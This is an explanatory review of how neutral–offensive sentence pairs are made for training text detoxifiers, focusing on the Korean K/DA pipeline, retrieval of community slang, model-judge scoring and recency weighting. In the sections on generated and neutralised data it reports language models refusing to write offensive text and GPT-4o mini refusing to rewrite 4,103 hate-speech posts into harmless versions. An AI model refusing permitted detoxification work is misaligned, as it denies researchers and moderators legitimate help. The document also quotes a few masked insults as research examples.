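# Generating offensive training text that keeps up with new slang: retrieval, filtering and quality checks

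## What neutral–toxic pairs are for and why they go out of date

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of offensive text to remove the offense while keeping the meaning. It is a form of style transfer, in which a program changes how a text sounds (from casual to formal, for example) but not what it says. The obvious use is moderation. Deleting an abusive comment also deletes any point the commenter had, and *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov and colleagues, 2026) presents rewriting as the alternative. In a typical case from *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), a crowd worker turned "so why would anyone believe this moron?" into "so why would anyone believe this person?"

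Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, defined a good rewrite for a competition covering 15 languages as one that is non-toxic, keeps as much of the content as possible and reads fluently. They allowed small mistakes because most of the originals were social-media posts. Some texts cannot be rewritten to that standard. For example, removing the insult from "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" leaves very little content. Logacheva and colleagues let their workers decline such sentences, and they got at least one acceptable rewrite for 12,610 of the 21,000 offensive sentences they sent out.

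### Learning from pairs

The most direct way to teach a model to detoxify text is to show it neutral–toxic pairs, each made up of a neutral sentence and an offensive version with the same content. In training, the model reads the offensive sentence and practises producing the neutral one. *K/DA* (Jeon, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic pipeline that makes such pairs in Korean by working in the opposite direction, starting from a neutral sentence and adding the offence. In one pair, which the paper prints in translation, the neutral sentence is "lol home shopping is totally an elderly people thing" and the offensive one is "lol home shopping is totally a b––––– thing", where the dashes mask a slur for old people.

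The two sentences in a pair differ only in the slur, so the pair shows what to change. Without pairs, a developer has a set of rude sentences and a set of polite ones, on different subjects, and nothing in either set separates a sentence's rudeness from its content. For example, given "your types of examples are idiotic", a program that deletes bad words returned "your types of examples are." A model trained without pairs reversed the opinion and called the examples "very interesting". The model that Logacheva and colleagues trained on pairs wrote "Your types of examples are not good."

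Human raters then judged several systems on 200 test sentences. They found the paired model's rewrite inoffensive, faithful and fluent 76% of the time, against 37% for the best method without pairs. The gap is large, but the methods it beat date from 2021 or earlier, and the comparison included no current large language model. In more recent work on smaller languages, Alimova and colleagues conclude from a review of earlier work that good paired data contributes most to success.

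People don't post insults with polite versions next to them, so somebody has to write the missing half of each pair. Few pairs are available outside English and Russian. *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human-written multilingual collection it uses for comparison has 400 public pairs per language. Jeon and colleagues consider it prohibitively costly to keep people writing new pairs as slang changes. That seems too strong for English, since all of ParaDetox cost $811.55 and about 1,000 pairs were enough for good automatic scores. The claim is more plausible for the newest slang of one Korean forum, because the workers would have to know the slang first.

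### Offence without swear words

Explicit offensiveness uses plain profanity or well-known slurs, while implicit offensiveness expresses insult or contempt without either. *Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) gives the mild example "You sing like a dying bird" and also lists stereotypes, jokes, sarcasm, rhetorical questions and euphemisms such as "I'm not excited about your existence". It reported that classifiers at the time reliably caught only explicit abuse. Later papers make similar complaints. *Cracking the Code* (2025) reports that existing methods have high detection rates for explicit hate speech, and *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes the algorithms on online platforms as often ineffective against sarcasm and metaphor.

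Jeon and colleagues found that the usual definition of implicit offensiveness, a tone of disregard or mockery without slurs, was too narrow for what people write in Korean online communities. They collected 1,000 comments and used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2023, to label them. It labeled 55% neutral, 22% explicitly offensive and 23% implicitly offensive. Of the implicit comments, 36% were disregard and mockery, 53% were slang that members of a community understand and outsiders mostly do not, and 11% were profanity respelled to escape detection. K/DA's term for the last two categories together is trend-aligned slang, which makes up 64% of the implicit comments, or roughly 150 of the 1,000.

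These percentages are only a rough guide. The chart's caption describes all 1,000 comments as "offensive", although most were labelled neutral. If the researchers sampled comments without selecting for offence, then 45% of what these communities post is offensive. If they had already selected offensive comments, then GPT-4 Turbo missed the offence in more than half of them, and the implicit share is probably too low. It is unclear from the paper which is true. Its human checks cover only later filters, and the 11% for respelled profanity is only about 25 comments. Still, roughly half of the offence identified came without plain swearing. According to Jeon and colleagues, language models tend to produce the explicit kind, so data generated in the simplest way would under-represent the other half.

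There is also disagreement about what counts as implicit abuse. Wiegand and colleagues counted a post as explicit if it contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. When they checked 2,500 supposedly implicit posts by hand, 14.5% contained an abusive word missing from the lexicon, and they classed those posts as explicit abuse that the count had missed. By that reasoning, a good deal of K/DA's community slang is also explicit, even though the list-makers had not yet learned the words. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but whether a slur is "well-known" also depends on who is reading and when, so the same slur can go from implicit to explicit once enough people know it.

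### Why the vocabulary keeps moving

Slang changes anyway, and moderation speeds it up. When a forum's administrators ban a word, users who still want to say it switch to a variant that sounds or looks similar, which people read easily but programs often fail to recognise. Then the administrators ban the variant. Jeon and colleagues describe this happening to trend-aligned slang in Korean, but it also happens in other languages and with words that aren't insults. Wording that people adopt to get past automated moderation is called algospeak, and *Stronger Together* (2025) gives "unalive" for "kill" as an example. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) describes TikTok users adopting spellings such as "str8" for the same reason. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) treats the problem as self-perpetuating, since banning particular terms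 leads users to new ones that get round the bans.

Pairs collected in one year contain that year's slang. A model trained only on them has no examples of how to rewrite the next year's slang, so Jeon and colleagues expect its performance to decline. Asking a language model for new examples does not solve this on its own, because the model has trouble producing slang that appeared after its training data ends.

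### Looking up slang and scoring the results

K/DA keeps the slang outside the model in a text store, a searchable collection of community posts. A program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. This helps find posts that a keyword search could miss, since a neutral sentence and an offensive post on the same subject may not share a single word. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' geometric lengths. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and give 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

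Retrieval-augmented generation means looking up relevant texts and putting them in a language model's prompt before it writes. For the home-shopping sentence, the program might fetch posts about shopping or old people, and one of them may contain the current slang. The model can then use a word that was not in its training data.

K/DA uses a model judge, a language model that classifies or scores texts, for most of the checks on its output. The scores come from a method called G-Eval, in which GPT-4 Turbo receives a written criterion, a list of things to check and a marking guide, and returns a score from 1 to 5. On the scale for overall offensiveness, 1 is a harmless sentence and 4 or 5 is a clearly offensive one. On the scale for implicit offensiveness, a 4 or 5 requires a sentence that offends without any commonly known rude word. A 1 covers both friendly sentences and sentences with plain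 profanity, so a low average can mean that the data is polite or that it is crude. Two further scales rate fluency and pair consistency, which is how closely the two halves of a pair match in content.

A detoxifier's training data should score high for offensiveness, and its output should score low. A low score proves little by itself, because a model can get one by deleting most of the sentence, and that loss shows up only in measures of consistency and fluency.

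Model judges also have weaknesses. Dementieva and colleagues compared several of them with human ratings in nine languages, and the correlation on fluency stayed below 0.35. This may be partly because the human raters marked the great majority of texts as fluent, which left little variation for a judge to match.

Much other work on detoxification reports a joint score, J, in place of G-Eval. Automatic scorers rate each rewritten sentence for non-toxicity, similarity to the original and fluency, each between 0 and 1. J is the average, over all n test sentences, of the three numbers multiplied together:

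$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{non-toxicity}_i \times \text{similarity}_i \times \text{fluency}_i$$

Suppose a system rewrites "Only a clown would take that bus" as "I would not take that bus", and the rewrite scores 1 for non-toxicity, 0.8 for similarity and 0.9 for fluency. Its combined score is 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the system then copies a second insult unchanged, that sentence scores 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, because when the scores are multiplied, perfect fluency cannot make up for an insult that remains. J, the average over the two sentences, is 0.36.

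Even human rewrites score well below 1. On a Tatar test set, Alimova and colleagues report 0.825 for human rewrites and 0.695 for the best system, their own. The best general-purpose language model reached 0.636. Their system's lead may come partly from its selection step, which ranks 180 generated versions of each sentence using the same similarity model as J and a toxicity classifier closely related to J's.

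J has also been a poor predictor of how people rate a rewrite. In the ParaDetox experiments, the best methods trained without pairs scored 0.62 and the model trained on pairs scored 0.68, but human raters saw a much larger difference. Logacheva and colleagues found almost no correlation between J and the human version of the score. Researchers have since replaced some of the scorers in the formula. When *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared three versions in nine languages, the older one matched human ratings worst in every language. J scores from 2022 and 2026 are therefore not on the same scale, and neither can be converted into a G-Eval score.

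A developer first decides where the offensive half of each pair will come from, then gathers recent community posts into a text store. For each neutral sentence, a program retrieves related posts and a language model writes several candidate offensive versions. The first filter removes candidates that have lost the content of the neutral sentence, and the second removes those that are harmless or merely crude. The developer compares the remaining candidates with how people really write, trains a detoxification model on them and tests that model. When the slang has changed, the developer collects new posts from the communities and repeats the steps.

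## Choosing where the offensive half comes from

The offensive half of a pair can be a real post or text generated by a program. Real posts have the vocabulary people use, but they come without neutral versions. A program can generate both halves together, but someone has to check that people really write like that.

### Collecting and labelling posts

The most familiar approach is to copy comments from websites and have people label them. Moon, Cho and Lee (2020), in *BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection*, started from 10.4 million comments on Korean entertainment news. They favoured comments with the most downvotes, which should have made offensive ones easy to find, and had three people label each of about 10,000. Even so, 41.8% of the 9,400 comments in the finished BEEP dataset were neither hateful nor offensive.

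*Why do I feel offended?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduces KODOLI, a larger dataset of about 38,500 comments, mostly from the forum DC Inside and from news articles. Of these, 65.4% are not offensive. KODOLI also has a "likely offensive" class for sarcasm, irony, rude jokes and non-malicious swearing.

People often disagree about these labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.496 for hate speech in BEEP and 0.42 for offensiveness in KODOLI. Classifiers also have trouble with borderline comments. The best one that Park and colleagues trained had an F1 score (a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of 77 on offensive comments and only 41 on likely offensive ones.

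Both datasets are also old. KODOLI's forum and news comments date from 2020 and 2021. BEEP's comments end in February 2020, and the news platform they came from has since closed the comment sections on its entertainment articles, so nobody can add newer comments from the same source.

### Asking a model, or translating

Instead of collecting offensive text, a developer can ask a language model to write it, although models often refuse. In *Generation of Korean Offensive Language by Leveraging Large Language Models*, Shin, Song and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write 10,000 comments, half of them offensive, each in response to a Korean tweet. They called both the method and the dataset K-OMG and meant the data for training detectors.

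Offensive text generated by prompting a model trains classifiers fairly well. Shin and colleagues trained four classifiers on each of several datasets and tested them on KOLD, a hand-labelled Korean collection. Average accuracy was 71.0% after training on K-OMG, which was generated this way, and 70.4% after training on BEEP, which is hand-labelled. Training on KOLD's own data gave 79.8%. K-OMG may have had a small advantage, because its prompts contained sample comments from KOLD. The weakness of prompting is its limited vocabulary. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) reports that models asked for toxic text repeat a narrow range of expressions.

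Translating an existing dataset takes even less work. *A Large-scale Comprehensive Abusiveness Detection Dataset with Multifaceted Labels from Reddit* (Song, Ryu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CADD, a collection of English Reddit posts labelled in detail and kept with their context. Korean researchers have machine-translated it, but much of the offence was lost. In one example from Jeon and colleagues, an English racial slur became the ordinary Korean term for Black people.

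Shin and colleagues also found that adding 7,000 of the translated posts to KOLD's training set lowered average accuracy from 79.8% to about 70%. Adding the same number of K-OMG comments instead raised it slightly, to 80.1%.

### Keeping the real post and writing the neutral half

The offensive half can also be a real post, with a model writing the neutral version. Moskovskiy and colleagues built the SynthDetoxM dataset this way in German, French, Spanish and Russian. They took posts that people had labelled toxic in public datasets and split the long ones into sentences. They then used Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, to find toxic passages, and dropped sentences that contained none. The number of texts left ranged from 4,310 in French to 15,697 in Russian.

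Nine open models then wrote neutral versions, with human-written rewrites as examples in their prompts. A classifier removed refusals, and another check removed any rewrite that had not cut the toxicity score by at least half. Moskovskiy and colleagues ranked the remaining rewrites by non-toxicity multiplied by similarity to the original. This product is low for copies of the input, which are still toxic, and for any refusals the classifier missed, which are unrelated to the original. The top-ranked rewrites became the dataset, which has 4,000 pairs per language and 16,000 in all.

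SynthDetoxM tested its synthetic pairs by training a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters on them and, separately, on MultiParaDetox, a human-written collection with 400 public pairs per language. The joint score J was 0.484 in German, 0.521 in Russian and 0.471 in Spanish with all the synthetic pairs, compared with 0.383, 0.434 and 0.335 with the human-written pairs.

That comparison gives the synthetic side ten times as much data. The synthetic side was still ahead with only 400 pairs per language, scoring 0.463, 0.478 and 0.416. However, a second table in the paper gives different scores for what appear to be the same models, and there the lead with equal amounts of data almost disappears in German (0.460 against 0.446) and Russian (0.475 against 0.472). Only the Spanish lead is clear in both tables. It seems safe to conclude that model-written neutral halves are about as useful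 for training as human-written ones, and that a developer can have many more of them.

SynthDetoxM covers only explicit toxicity, and its source datasets came out between 2019 and 2021, so it is of little use for new slang. These limits come from the choice of source posts, and the method doesn't rule out using newer or subtler ones.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in the same way. They first had it rewrite the offensive sentences from ParaDetox, the English dataset for which crowd workers wrote the neutral halves. Then they trained one small model on the workers' rewrites and a second on GPT-4o mini's. The second model's output was more fluent (0.91 against 0.71) and slightly less toxic, but less similar to the original (0.70 against 0.85). Yuan and colleagues call the two datasets comparable, which seems generous, since the reason to rewrite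 a comment instead of deleting it is to keep its content.

ParaDeHate started with 11,905 real hate-speech posts. GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite 4,103 of them, and a second attempt recovered 474, leaving 8,276 pairs. Models can therefore refuse often even when the task is to make a text harmless. The refused posts were probably among the worst, which would make the hate speech in the dataset milder than in its sources.

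Yuan and colleagues describe checking the rewrites for lost content and remaining toxicity. But in the same figures, 11,905 − 4,103 + 474 is exactly 8,276, so either every rewrite passed both checks or the failures are still in the dataset.

### How K/DA's data compares

K/DA puts retrieved community posts in the prompt to try to get both current vocabulary and a matching neutral sentence. To compare its output with four other Korean datasets, Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo score 500 samples from each on the 1-to-5 scales.

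| Dataset | Where the offensive text comes from | Overall offensiveness | Implicit offensiveness | Pair consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K/DA | Model with retrieved posts | 2.719 | 2.622 | 4.060 |
| KODOLI | Labelled posts | 3.293 | 2.554 | – |
| K-OMG | Model without retrieval | 3.770 | 2.399 | 1.393 |
| BEEP | Labelled comments | 2.300 | 2.206 | – |
| Translated CADD | Machine translation | 2.963 | 1.861 | 1.458 |

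The gap in consistency is very large, but it is a poor measure of quality because K-OMG and CADD pair each context with a reply that was not meant as a rewrite. In one K-OMG pair, the context is "Shouldn't (he/she) say sorry first?" and the comment is "Shouldn't you rather feel sorry about your face?" The comment works as an insulting reply, but its content is different. The scoring instructions also require GPT-4 Turbo to check that one sentence is not a direct answer to the other, so these datasets were bound to score badly.

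Most of K/DA's lead over the other datasets comes from asking a model for a rewrite rather than from its filters, since its candidates already averaged 3.80 before any filtering. The table can't show what retrieval adds, because none of the other datasets was made by asking a model for offensive rewrites without retrieved posts.

On implicit offensiveness, K/DA leads KODOLI by 0.068 points. The two averages have standard errors of 0.050 and 0.047, so the standard error of the difference is

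$$\sqrt{0.050^2 + 0.047^2} \approx 0.069$$

The gap is therefore about one standard error, and chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly a third of the time. The lead over K-OMG is about three standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

K/DA also had an advantage because GPT-4 Turbo had already filtered its candidates for implicit offensiveness, using much the same criteria that it later used to score them. Before filtering, the candidates averaged 2.33, below both KODOLI and K-OMG. Jeon and colleagues don't say whether their KODOLI and BEEP samples came only from comments labelled offensive, and any harmless comments in those samples would have lowered the averages. K/DA's filtered output is probably about as implicitly offensive as real posts that nobody had filtered for that quality.

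The human ratings don't support the claim that K/DA is more offensive than K-OMG. Fifteen raters gave 50 K/DA samples an average of 4.20 for offensiveness, and Jeon and colleagues compared this with 3.24 for K-OMG. But 3.24 matches the rating of a prompt design that Shin and colleagues tested and did not use for their dataset. The design they did use was rated 4.52, higher than K/DA. That rating is based on only ten comments and five raters, so it doesn't establish that K-OMG is more offensive either.

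### Why not neutralise the current posts?

One objection to K/DA is that it needs a collection of recent offensive posts before it can write anything, and anyone who has such a collection could have a model neutralise the posts instead. The offensive half would then be real, so there would be no need to imitate it.

Jeon and colleagues argue that scraped text is poor training material. Some of it is fragments, such as one syllable repeated twenty times or the single word "Advertisement2". Some has puzzling labels. In KODOLI, for example, a comment about the meaning of a former president's name is labeled abusive, while one about wanting to blow up China is labeled not offensive. Other posts make no sense outside their thread.

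The point about fragments is weak because they are easy to remove. K/DA itself discards duplicates and comments with fewer than 4 or more than 50 words before storing the rest, and the same rule would work for posts that a model will neutralise.

K/DA also has the problem of unclear labels. It has a model judge decide which generated posts are offensive, instead of having someone decide which collected posts are. When Jeon and colleagues had 15 people apply the filter for implicit offensiveness, the raters' agreement was only 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

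Missing context is the best of the three arguments. "Typical of him" may be a nasty remark in its thread, but a model can't neutralise it properly without knowing who he is and what he did. Collecting the parent post would help, except when a post refers to something the whole forum knows about. BEEP already supplies the title of the article each comment appeared under.

There are two better arguments for K/DA than the ones stressed in the paper. One is that it keeps mistakes about slang out of the text that the detoxifier learns to produce. A model has to understand the slang in a post to neutralise it. If it doesn't, it will leave the word in or guess at the meaning, and the detoxifier will learn from the mistake. K/DA takes the neutral sentence from an existing collection of informal social-media text, so a misused slang word ends up only in the input. That is still bad, but probably less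 so, since the detoxifier still learns to write a sensible sentence.

The other argument for starting from neutral sentences is that many insults, as ParaDetox's workers found, have no content to keep in a neutral rewrite. K/DA always has a neutral half because it starts from one. But its offensive sentences can only cover the topics of the neutral ones, and a topic such as home shopping may not come up on a political forum.

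The nearest thing to a direct test is Jeon and colleagues' comparison of K/DA, run on English sentences, with ParaDetox, which consists of real posts that people neutralised. ParaDetox scored higher than K/DA's English pairs for consistency (4.38 against 2.56) but lower for implicit offensiveness (1.26 against 2.27). The consistency result favours neutralising, although people wrote ParaDetox's neutral halves and a model might lose more of the content. The low implicit score mostly reflects the kind of posts in ParaDetox, and a developer could choose others.

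The missing experiment is to have a model neutralise the offensive posts in K/DA's own text store and train a detoxifier on the result. When Jeon and colleagues trained detoxifiers, they compared their data only with K-OMG and translated CADD, neither of which was made for training detoxifiers. Until someone runs the missing experiment, the objection mostly stands. K/DA's reply is a good argument against using scraped posts carelessly, but not against selecting them, keeping their context and then neutralising them.

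### When each approach makes sense

Neutralising real posts seems the better default when a developer has plenty of recent posts that make sense on their own and a model that knows the slang. A few members of the community can quickly check whether the model knows the slang by reading a sample of its rewrites.

Retrieval makes more sense when a new word has appeared in only a few posts. Neutralising those posts would give only a few pairs, whereas K/DA can, in principle, use the word in many different sentences. Retrieval also suits a developer who needs pairs on particular subjects, or whose collected posts mostly contain nothing but insults. In these cases the extra filtering is probably worthwhile.

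Asking a model directly for offensive text is reasonable for training a detector when the vocabulary doesn't have to be current. For detoxification, the model should be asked to rewrite a given sentence, not reply to it. Translation is hard to recommend for slang. Accuracy fell when Shin and colleagues mixed translated posts into good Korean data, which suggests that adding translations can be worse than adding nothing.

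Labelling posts by hand is too slow to keep a large training set current, but a few hundred freshly labelled posts are still the best test set, however the developer makes the training pairs. A test set of generated sentences would mostly measure how well the detoxifier handles the kinds of sentences the generator tends to produce.

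## Collecting community text and retrieving from it

Retrieval can only supply slang from posts that the developer has collected and that meet the search's criteria for a match.

### Building K/DA's store

Jeon and colleagues collected 185,968 comments from three Korean sites with Selenium, a program that operates a web browser automatically. They took 143,754 (77%) from recent popular posts on FM Korea, 39,991 (22%) from daily popular posts on Ilbe, and 2,223 (1%) from a DC Inside page about a conservative politician. They saved the title, the number of likes and the comment.

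Removing image-heavy material, blank entries, duplicates and anything outside the 4-to-50-word limits reduced this to 92,953 comments, almost exactly half, with an average length of about ten words. Removing duplicates helps retrieval, because otherwise several of the retrieved comments could be copies of the same one. The four-word minimum probably excluded some useful comments, because many insults are short and Korean attaches particles and endings to words, so three words can make a complete sentence. Jeon and colleagues don't report how many comments each rule removed, so it is hard to tell how much slang was lost.

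K/DA converts the remaining comments into embeddings with *KR-SBERT*, a Korean model published by Park and Shin (2021). It scales every embedding to length 1 and stores the results in a flat index built with Faiss, an open-source library for searching embeddings. According to Faiss' *File IndexFlat.h*, a flat index keeps the full vectors and searches them exhaustively, so the program checks all 92,953 comments for each neutral sentence. Faster indexes for very large collections skip some comparisons and can miss a close match. If K/DA's search misses a useful comment, the comment's embedding must be too far from the neutral sentence's.

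### Why distance and cosine give the same ranking

K/DA's index measures straight-line distance, although Jeon and colleagues describe the search as using cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1 it makes no difference. The squared distance between two embeddings a and b is

$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

because both lengths are 1 and the product a·b is then the cosine. A cosine of 0.8 gives a squared distance of 0.4, and a cosine of 0.5 gives 1. A higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so both measures pick the same nearest comments, as *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves formally. *The Faiss library* (2024) explains that Faiss leaves out measures like cosine because a user can get them by preparing the embeddings first.

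For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96. Scaled to length 1, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance between the scaled lists is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which matches the formula 2 − 2 × cosine, here 2 − 2 × 0.96.

Without the scaling, cosine similarity and squared distance can rank comments differently. Suppose the neutral sentence is at (1, 0). A comment at (3, 0) points in the same direction, so its cosine is 1, but its squared distance is 4. A comment at (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of only 0.8 but a squared distance of 0.4, so a search by distance would wrongly rank it first.

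### What a similarity search finds

The search finds comments on the same subject as the neutral sentence, but they may not contain slang. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, the neutral sentence is "Give me something clickbaity", and one retrieved comment is "From the start, the article didn't make sense and felt off." This comment is relevant but, at least in translation, contains no slang for a model to reuse. Another retrieved comment, which complains about "trashy journalists", is more useful.

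Jeon and colleagues also noticed that searches on calm subjects tend to return mild comments, while searches on very controversial ones can return a lot of plain profanity. Neither is ideal for a dataset of implicit offence.

Embeddings trained to capture meaning are generally bad at capturing style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets. In one task, a model had to match texts by style and ignore a decoy on the same topic. The best model in the main comparison, which was trained for style, was right 44% of the time, compared with 15% for a general-purpose model of the same broad type as KR-SBERT. The tests didn't include Korean, but KR-SBERT probably has the same weakness.

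It makes more sense to keep searching by topic and score each stored comment separately for slang than to switch to a style embedding. The search starts from a neutral sentence, so the comments closest to it in style would also be neutral.

New slang is also a problem because KR-SBERT dates from 2021. When a comment contains a newer word, the model has to place it mostly by the surrounding words. Comments average ten words, so there is usually some context, but a comment that is mostly new slang could be placed almost anywhere in the embedding space.

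Slang also reuses ordinary words. *From Utterances to Networks* (Wang, Underwood and Sun, 2026) covers 54 Reddit communities whose moderators keep slang glossaries. In the community for the fantasy novels *A Song of Ice and Fire*, users put "book!" before a name to mean the character in the novels rather than the television version. An embedding model could easily represent this as a general remark about books.

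Wang and colleagues used small language models to check whether a comment used a word in its slang sense. The best model had an F1 score of 93 out of 100 when given one word and its definition, and 84 when it had to go through a whole glossary. Their system processed 10,000 comments in about four minutes on a single graphics processor, so a store the size of K/DA's would take under 40 minutes. A developer could mark the slangy comments this way and retrieve only from those. But someone has to add each word to the glossary first, so the newest slang is the most likely to be missing.

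### Favouring newer comments

K/DA does not describe weighting comments by date, and Jeon and colleagues did not save the dates. This probably does little harm when all the comments come from one round of collecting recent posts, but it matters more once a developer adds new comments to old ones. Deleting all comments over a year old would be simple but would also remove slang that people still use.

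Time-aware retrieval keeps the old comments and gives newer ones an advantage. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses the score

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cos(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\, 0.5^{\,\text{age}/h}$$

where q is the query, d is the stored text and α is the weight on similarity. The half-life h is the number of days it takes for the recency part to fall by half. The default settings are α = 0.7 and h = 14 days. Take two invented comments, one of them eight weeks old and the other two weeks old:

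| Comment | Cosine | Age | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.80 | 56 days | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 | 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.579 |
| Newer | 0.74 | 14 days | 0.5¹ = 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.668 |

The older comment would rank first on cosine similarity alone, but the combined score ranks the newer one first. With a half-life of 180 days, the two would be practically tied at 0.802.

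The default settings give too much weight to recency for slang. A comment posted today gets the full 0.3 for recency and a very old one gets almost nothing, so a new comment with a cosine of 0.40 ranks above an old one with a cosine of 0.80. The search is then likely to return comments on the wrong subject. Grofsky chose 14 days for computer security logs, and slang usually stays in use much longer.

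Grofsky's results are mixed. One test used 4,500 public descriptions of software vulnerabilities and five queries, each asking for the latest vulnerabilities of a given type. Cosine alone never put the newest relevant description in the top ten. The combined score did so for two queries with the default settings and for three when α was 0.3. But the share of the top ten that was on topic fell from 84% with cosine alone to 68% with α at 0.3. Five queries are too few to settle on a weight, but they show that favoring recent text makes the results somewhat less relevant.

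The newest relevant description was among the 50 most similar for only one of the five queries, so a system that shortlists 50 texts by similarity and then re-ranks them by date would have missed it for the other four. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, acknowledge the same limit in their system, which finds the right version of a regulation by re-ranking a shortlist by a weighted sum of similarity and fit in time. K/DA could easily avoid the problem by applying the combined score to every comment. This would add little computation, because its flat index already compares the neutral sentence with all of them.

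*RAG or Learning?* (2026) instead sets a target period and penalises only texts outside it, more heavily the further away they are. This seems better suited to slang, since a comment from last week is not obviously more useful than one from last month. *Re3* (2025) learns the balance between relevance and recency rather than fixing it. Doing the same for slang would first require examples of which retrieved comments had been useful.

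All these methods favour new comments, but a new comment may contain only old slang, such as a ten-year-old insult. To find new words, a developer could look for ones that have become more common in recent comments than in older ones. Comparing with a long earlier period is probably better than comparing with just the week before. When Grofsky tried to detect growing and shrinking topics in artificial security logs, switching to a longer comparison period raised the F1 score from 0.08 to 0.49.

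Events can also skew the collected text. Wang and colleagues describe a slang term whose use jumped when a new game mode came out and then levelled off. A store collected that week would overstate the term's importance.

### How many comments to retrieve

Retrieving only a few comments limits the variety of what a model writes, but retrieving many brings in irrelevant ones when the store has little on the subject. Jeon and colleagues point to earlier work that trained a model to choose how many to retrieve, but that approach needs extra data and training. K/DA instead runs the generation step with 0, 3, 5, 7 and 9 comments in the prompt, which gives five candidates for each neutral sentence. The filters then select which candidates to keep.

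The five prompts are less varied than they look. The project page from Jeon and colleagues describes retrieving nine similar sentences, so the smaller sets are presumably the top of that list, and every prompt that includes comments would contain the three nearest ones. If those three are irrelevant, four of the five candidates are generated from prompts with irrelevant comments.

K/DA also describes no minimum similarity, so the search returns nine comments even when they match poorly. A minimum would be easy to add, and the number retrieved would then depend on how many comments in the store are similar enough. A rule against near-identical comments would also help, because removing exact duplicates doesn't catch a comment copied with one word changed.

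To test whether the number of comments mattered, Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rank the five versions of each sentence by implicit offensiveness. The test apparently covered 83 sentences, since the counts in their chart add up to 83 for each rank. Using 0 or 3 comments tended to produce more of the top-ranked versions, although 7 and 9 also produced a good number. If the number of comments made no difference, each setting would come first about 17 times. They conclude that using a range of numbers improves the candidates.

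That conclusion needs another experiment, because the benefit could come simply from making five attempts. The best of five will usually be better than a single attempt, even if all five use the same prompt. A fair test would compare K/DA's five candidates with five written without retrieved comments, or with five written using three retrieved comments.

The good result for 0 is awkward for K/DA because those versions used nothing from the store. A developer who only wanted implicit offensiveness, as GPT-4 Turbo judges it, might reasonably skip retrieval. But sarcasm counts as implicit offensiveness and needs no new vocabulary, whereas the store is meant to supply current slang. The ranking didn't measure how current the slang was.

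There is some reason to expect retrieval to help with that. In *KoNeoBench*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 1,785 Korean words that had appeared in the news since 2020. On most tasks, such as choosing the right word for a sentence or writing a definition, the models averaged only about 30 to 50 out of 100. Most of the models came out after many of the words did, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the words' rarity is part of the problem, along with the models' training cutoffs. They also left out expressions specific to particular groups, which K/DA targets and which are probably harder still. Retrieving a few real comments that contain a rare word gives a model at least some information about how people use it.

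The same weakness makes GPT-4 Turbo a doubtful judge of this test. If it doesn't recognise a new insult, it may rank the sentence below an ordinary sarcastic one, making retrieval look less useful than it is. A better test would have community members judge which versions use current slang correctly, and then compare the settings from 0 to 9. The case for retrieval is plausible but unproven, especially as nobody has compared detoxifiers trained on data made with and without it.

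### Which communities to collect from

FM Korea supplied 77% of the comments that Jeon and colleagues collected. They don't give each site's share after cleaning. If the shares stayed the same, and comments from all three sites were equally relevant, an average set of nine comments would have seven from FM Korea and two from Ilbe. Only about one set in ten would include any from DC Inside. The real mix will vary by subject, and DC Inside comments should turn up more often for sentences about politics. But they come from a page about one politician, so they are a narrow sample even of political slang.

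A dominant site matters because so much slang is local. Wang and colleagues identified 3,965 glossary terms in their 54 Reddit communities, or about 73 per community. Many are harmless, such as abbreviations of book titles, but outsiders would still have trouble understanding them. There is no reason to think insults are less local. A forum's users are also likely to have more insults for other people than for themselves. A detoxifier trained on pairs made with that forum's slang would then have few examples of abuse aimed at those users.

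K/DA's focus on popular posts narrows the sample further. Comments on these posts probably use slang that most regular users already understand, and the sample could miss words that are just starting to spread in quieter parts of the site.

The 77% would be an advantage if FM Korea's own moderators used the detoxifier, but it is a serious limitation for a tool meant to work across Korean websites. A larger store would not necessarily fix it. The English version of K/DA has 234,166 sentences, about two and a half times as many as the Korean one, but Jeon and colleagues describe its sources only as online communities, so it is hard to judge whose slang it covers.

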